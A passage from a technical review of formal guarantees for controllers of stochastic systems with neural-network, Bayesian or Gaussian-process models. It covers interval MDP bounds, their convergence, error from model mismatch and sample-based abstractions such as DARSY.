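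If the system spreads nearby states apart, a reachable set can be larger than a cell no matter how fine the grid is. No reachable set then fits inside a single cell, so every lower bound is zero. In Gracia and Lahijanian's counterexample, disturbances with a total probability of 0.5 carry the system into the goal. The reachable set for each of these disturbances touches at least two goal cells, so the upper bounds for the goal cells add up to at least one. The adversary can send every run to the goal or none, so the satisfaction bounds stay at 0 and 1 on every grid with cells below a certain size.

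The letter's intervals come from a Gaussian bell curve instead, and the share of that curve over a target cell changes smoothly as the prediction moves. In their introduction, Gracia and Lahijanian list the letter among methods they call asymptotically optimal because these methods find the tightest intervals under restrictive assumptions, such as additive Gaussian noise. They don't prove this, and their own theorems assume bounded disturbances, which rules out Gaussian noise. The linear relaxation and the boxes of Theorem 1 also make the letter's intervals looser than the tightest possible.

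The limit can still be derived directly. Each source cell and action has a set of intervals for the moves out of that cell, and W is the largest total width of any such set on the grid. Any distribution the adversary picks differs from the true one by at most W in total. Since the value of landing in a cell is between zero and one, each step of the dynamic programming loses at most W. After k steps, the guaranteed probability is within kW of the best any strategy can achieve in k steps.

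Some runs may still be unfinished after k steps. Such a run must have stayed in the safe region throughout, which has probability at most p^k for the p < 1 introduced earlier. The guarantee therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most

kW + p^k.

Choosing a large k makes the second term small, and a fine enough grid then makes the first term small too, because W shrinks with the cells. The linear relaxation tightens as a cell shrinks, so the box around the predictions shrinks in proportion, and nearby predictions give nearly the same bell curve. In one dimension, W is at most 0.78 if the predictions span one standard deviation of noise, and at most 0.08 if they span a tenth of that. These limits hold no matter how finely the target cells are divided.

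The letter's claim about the limit is therefore correct if every cell in the grid shrinks in every direction. The refinement rule doesn't guarantee this, since it may leave some cells uncut or keep cutting others along one axis. Convergence can also be very slow. The formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.05 over 20 steps only if W is below 0.0025, which limits the predictions from each cell to a span of about 0.003 standard deviations. The formula adds up worst cases, so the actual shortfall should be smaller.

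The pendulum results are consistent with this analysis. The noise in the pendulum model was Gaussian, so the bounds would eventually converge as the grid became finer, but with cells dozens of standard deviations wide, the intervals behave much like those built from reachable sets. The predictions from one cell spread over several others, and the lower bound for each of these can be close to zero.

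### Other ways to get tighter bounds

Set-valued models, which Gracia and Lahijanian proposed in 2025, remove the flaw in the counterexample. These models track each piece of the disturbance separately, and the adversary chooses only where in its reachable set the system lands. Suppose a piece with probability 0.5 leads to one of two cells, both in the goal. An IMDP gives each cell a probability interval from 0 to 0.5, so the adversary can avoid both. In a set-valued model the system must land in one of them, so the probability of reaching the goal is at least 0.5.

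Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) proved that set-valued models have vanishing ambiguity. They tested a set-valued model and an IMDP on a one-dimensional temperature controller with 20 steps to reach its target range. The gap between the bounds narrowed to within 2 percentage points in eight rounds of refinement for the set-valued model, but did not narrow for the IMDP.

In *Scalable Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems via Structural IMDP Abstractions* (2024), Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti use structure in the noise to reduce the number of intervals their model needs. When the noise is independent across axes, the model stores intervals for the one-axis factors of each probability instead of for the whole product. On a five-dimensional grid with 10 divisions per axis, an ordinary IMDP may need 100,000 intervals for each source cell and action, while the structured model needs 50. The structured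 model also restricts the adversary to distributions with this product form, which tightens the bounds. Their tests included a seven-dimensional system.

Another approach, the stochastic barrier function, bounds the probability of staying safe without computing probabilities for moves between cells. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022), Mazouz, Lahijanian, Laurenti and colleagues apply it to the same kind of network model as in the letter. The function assigns each state a non-negative number, which is at least one on the unsafe set and at most some small ε at the start. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε − cN. For example, with ε = 0.01, c = 0.001 and N = 50, this bound is 0.94.

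Mazouz and colleagues use linear relaxation to bound the network and then find B by convex optimisation. They report that the method handles networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. The method guarantees only safety, so it cannot by itself produce a strategy for a task such as φ2, which also requires visiting two destinations.

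## What the guarantee says about the real system

Theorem 2 bounds the probability of success for the neural network dynamic model. The bounds also hold for the machine behind the model if four assumptions are true:

- For every state in the safe region and every action, the trained network gives the true mean of the next state.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has the covariance that the user entered.
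- The controller knows the exact state at every step, since it has to look up the cell that contains it.
- The formula and the marked regions describe what the user actually wants.

Adams and colleagues take all four as given, but an error in the covariance alone can have a large effect. If the true standard deviation of the car's noise were 20% larger than the listed one, a centred car would leave the road about once in 120 steps instead of once in 630.

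Later work from the same research groups relaxes the assumption about noise. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances*, estimate the noise distribution from samples. They form a set of distributions close to the observed one, large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. The adversary may pick any distribution in the set. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, use similar sets to track how uncertainty about the noise and the starting state spreads over time. Both methods still need correct equations for the dynamics.

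### When "always avoid O" stops applying

In the letter, a path succeeds once an initial stretch satisfies the formula, so the overtaking car has to avoid O only until it reaches D. A lower bound of 0.95 therefore covers only the drive to D. After that, every action has the same value, so the strategy could steer the car into O without lowering its score.

When the task has no goal and is only G(¬O), the rule makes an initial stretch of one state enough, so every path that starts outside O succeeds immediately. Every strategy then gets the same score, so the method can't be used to choose one that keeps the system out of O over one that lets it enter later.

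A minimum length in the formula fixes both problems. Gracia and colleagues use the same rule about initial stretches, but their version of LTLf includes the operator "next", which the letter leaves out. The formula Xφ is true if there is a next step and φ holds there. With this operator, a user can write

G(¬O) ∧ F(D ∧ X¹⁰ true),

which requires the run to last at least ten more steps after a visit to D, and the car to avoid O throughout. The automaton needs about ten extra states to count the steps. Similarly, G(¬O) ∧ X¹⁰⁰ true requires the car to avoid O for the next 100 steps.

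### What a small model error can cost

Suppose the network's prediction can be wrong by 0.1 standard deviations of noise. For the car's position, that is about 0.03 units on a road 2 units wide. Shifting a bell curve by this amount changes the probability of landing in any region by at most

2Φ(0.05) − 1 ≈ 0.04,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Adding up these changes over ten steps gives a loss of at most 0.40, so a certified 0.95 could fall to about 0.55.

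This sum is too pessimistic, because no task can lose the full 0.04 at every step. If the errors all push in the same direction, the total shift after N steps is 0.1N, but the combined noise has a standard deviation of √N. Relative to the noise, the shift is only 0.1√N. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the events whose probability differs most between two distributions, an error of up to δ standard deviations per step leaves a certified probability p at no less than

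Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ√N).

For a certified probability of 0.95, this gives:

| Largest error per step, in standard deviations | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |

A controller that keeps correcting its course may lose much less. But the less noise a system has, the more accurate its network must be for this argument to help. In ten Voorde's pendulum model, the noise in the cart's position had a standard deviation of 1.4 millimetres, so an error of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.14 millimetres. The limit on the error must also hold for every state and action the system might encounter, and a low average error on test data doesn't establish that.

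In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems in general should come with guarantees that hold relative to a world model and are produced using that model, a safety specification and a verifier. The letter has counterparts to all three. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible, but the letter uses a single fixed network, which leaves no margin for error.

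### Bayesian neural networks

A trained Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which reflects how well each setting of the weights fits the data. Where data are scarce, plausible settings can give very different predictions. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) showed how to bound the probability that such a model reaches a goal region G within N steps while staying in a safe set S. Their longer version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), added a way to compute the best action for each cell.

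The calculation works backward from the last step. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. It is one in G and zero outside both G and S. In S it is zero at the last step, and before that

V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) p(x′ | x, u) dx′,

where u is the action that the policy picks. The density p averages the bell curves for all possible weights w:

p(x′ | x, u) = ∫ N(x′ | f_w(x, u), σ²I) p(w | data) dw.

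These integrals are generally intractable, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute a lower bound for each one. For a cell q at step k, the simplest version of their method does the following:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and widen each weight into an interval, which gives a box of weights.
2. Enclose all the next states that are possible from q under any weights in the box and any noise below a cutoff.
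3. Keep the box if every cell that this enclosure touches has a guaranteed success probability of at least v.

After many draws, the lower bound for q is

v × ηⁿ × (posterior probability of the boxes kept),

where η is the probability that the noise in one coordinate is below the cutoff, and n is the number of coordinates. The boxes must not overlap, or the sum would count some weights twice. If v is 0.9, the boxes hold 80% of the posterior, η is 0.99 and n is 4, the bound is 0.69.

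With these values of η and n, which the main experiments use, the cutoff multiplies the bound by about 0.96 at each step. A starting state that needs at least ten steps to reach the goal therefore cannot have a bound above 0.67, however good the policy is.

In those experiments, a simulated point mass had to steer around obstacles in a plane. The model was a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Wicker and colleagues compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a synthesised one. The synthesis tries 100 possible forces in every cell and chooses the force with the best lower bound. For a horizon of 50 steps, certification took about 6 hours and synthesis about 8 hours on 90 logical processor cores. Each table entry gives the result for the trained policy, then for the synthesised one.

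| Obstacle layout | Success rate in simulation | Average lower bound | Share of states with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.789, 0.94 | 0.212, 0.789 | 0.639, 0.808 |
| v2 | 0.805, 0.94 | 0.192, 0.597 | 0.484, 0.624 |
| Zigzag | 0.815, 1.00 | 0.189, 0.710 | 0.193, 0.910 |

Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of three to four. The introduction gives a factor of eight to nine for one navigation task, which these results don't support. The success rates are also weak evidence about model error. The text describes the plotted runs of both policies as using the Bayesian network, but the caption for the synthesised policy places that policy's runs in the real environment.

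The method assumes that the posterior describes the system correctly, rather than assuming a correct network. Exact posteriors are intractable, so every bound depends on an approximation of the posterior. In 2021, Wicker and colleagues described their bounds as "valid only for a specifically trained" Bayesian network.

The method used to approximate the posterior can change the bounds considerably. Wicker and colleagues repeated the v1 test with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior, instead of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from it. The average bound rose from 0.212 to 0.399 for the trained policies, but the two methods gave similar bounds for the synthesised policies. They note that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. In their test it gave five to ten times less uncertainty about the dynamics than Hamiltonian Monte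 Carlo did, so a higher bound can come from an overconfident model.

### Weights that change at every step

The Bayesian model also draws new weights from the posterior at every step, although the physics of a real machine normally stays the same during a run. Redrawing makes the backward calculation possible, because if the weights stayed fixed, earlier moves would carry information about them and the current state would not be enough to predict the next one.

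Suppose the data leave two possibilities open: the chance of reaching the goal at each step is either 0 or 0.2, with equal odds. If the weights are fixed, the probability of reaching it within ten steps is

½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45.

If the model redraws them, the chance at each step is 0.1 on average, and the probability becomes

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Redrawing the weights is too optimistic here because the system gets a new chance of favourable physics at every step. It is too pessimistic about avoiding a crash. If the chance of a crash at each step is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the probability of surviving ten steps is 0.55 with fixed weights and 0.35 with redrawn ones. A reach-avoid task combines both effects, so a lower bound that is valid for the redrawn model can be too high for a machine with fixed physics.

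Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, also redraw weights at every step, but their guarantee avoids this problem. They study a Bayesian network that controls a system with known, noise-free dynamics. They look for a box of weights and a set of states such that no weights in the box can take the system out of the set or into an unsafe state. Because this holds for every sequence of weights from the box, it also holds if the weights never change.

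To use the guarantee, the controller rejects any weights outside the box. This works because an engineer can choose the controller, but rejecting weights in a model of the machine would only hide ways the machine might behave.

### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

Another approach is to bound the model's error and include it in the intervals. Jackson, Laurenti, Frew and Lahijanian did this in their 2021 paper on synthesis with Gaussian processes. Gaussian process regression fits a function to data and gives a standard deviation σ(x) for its prediction at each point. Under suitable assumptions, the true function stays within βσ(x) of the prediction throughout a region, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random data.

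In the one-dimensional example from the proof, the predictions from the source cell run from 0.2 to 1.2, and the probability of landing in [0, 1] is between 0.306 and 0.383. If each prediction may be off by up to 0.1, the true mean can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3, so the lower bound on the probability falls to 0.285 and the upper bound stays at 0.383.

The letter's method could use a margin in the same way. The hard part is proving a limit on the neural network's error. Enlarging the box around the predictions by that limit would make the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the argument for Theorem 2 would then apply to the real system, provided the other three assumptions held.

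For Gaussian processes, the proof assumes a limit on how complex the true function can be, rather than a correct model. The kernel, which sets how strongly the function's values at different points are related, also defines the measure of this complexity. The user must supply the limit and cannot confirm it from a finite set of data. If the limit is too low, β is too small and the guarantee may fail.

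Assumptions about the noise also remain. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, note that two methods based on Gaussian processes require additive noise that is either bounded or has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their method estimates the distribution of the next state without these restrictions, but its guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they hold in the limit of unlimited data. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)) for n data points and d dimensions. For a three-dimensional system like the car, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data.

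### Intervals built directly from samples

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds an IMDP from recorded transitions instead of a fitted model. Each transition consists of a state, an input and the next state. The method needs no formula for the dynamics or the noise, but it does need a Lipschitz constant L such that, under the same input and noise, two states a distance d apart have next states at most Ld apart.

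A sample starts at x in cell q and lands at x′. If r is the distance from x to the farthest point of q, then with the same input and noise the system would have landed within Lr of x′ from any starting point in q. Nazeri and colleagues draw a ball of this radius around x′, or a slightly larger one if the recorded input differs from the one they are analysing. They then count how many balls lie entirely inside a target cell and how many touch it.

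If 300 of 1,000 balls lie inside the target and 420 touch it, the observed shares are 0.30 and 0.42. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, widens this range to allow for chance. The whole IMDP has to be correct, so each interval needs a much higher confidence than the final guarantee. To be at least 95% confident that up to 10,000 intervals are all correct, Nazeri and colleagues allow each one an error probability of 0.05/10,000. At that level, the interval here runs from about 0.24 to 0.49.

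The method needs a lot of data. For a car with two position coordinates, Nazeri and colleagues used 200 million samples and a grid of only 144 cells. Building the IMDP took about 72 minutes. Their bounds were uninformative until they split each cell into smaller pieces, which shrank the balls and let the controller use different inputs within a cell.

Badings, Gracia and colleagues, including Lahijanian, present a software tool based on this method in *DARSY* (2026). DARSY can also bound the probability of landing in a block of neighbouring cells. A ball that crosses the border between two cells lies inside neither, but it may lie inside their block, so the two-layer model can count it towards a lower bound. The table shows lower bounds on the probability of success in three reach-avoid tests. Each bound holds with 99.9% confidence.

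| System | Model | 1,000 samples per cell and action | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional car | IMDP | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | IMDP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | Two-layer | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.743 |
| Temperature controller | IMDP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Temperature controller | Two-layer | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.738 |

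With 100,000 samples, both pendulum policies succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, so even the better bound of 0.743 was far below the observed success rate.

The guarantee depends on L much as the Gaussian process guarantee depends on its complexity limit. If L is too small, the balls miss some places where the system could land. Badings and colleagues note that finitely many observations cannot give a sound abstraction without some knowledge of this kind. They computed L beforehand in their tests, and experts can sometimes derive it from what they know about a machine.

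Every test of DARSY drew its samples from a simulator, which the tool can reset to the centre of any cell. Badings and colleagues say that the method would also work on a fixed set of experimental data, but collecting enough would be difficult. The largest car test has about 127,500 cells, so at 100,000 samples per cell, each action needs almost 13 billion samples. A real car that produced one sample per second would need about 400 years per action. Samples are easy to collect from a simulator, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator, and the proof again doesn't cover any difference between it and the real car.
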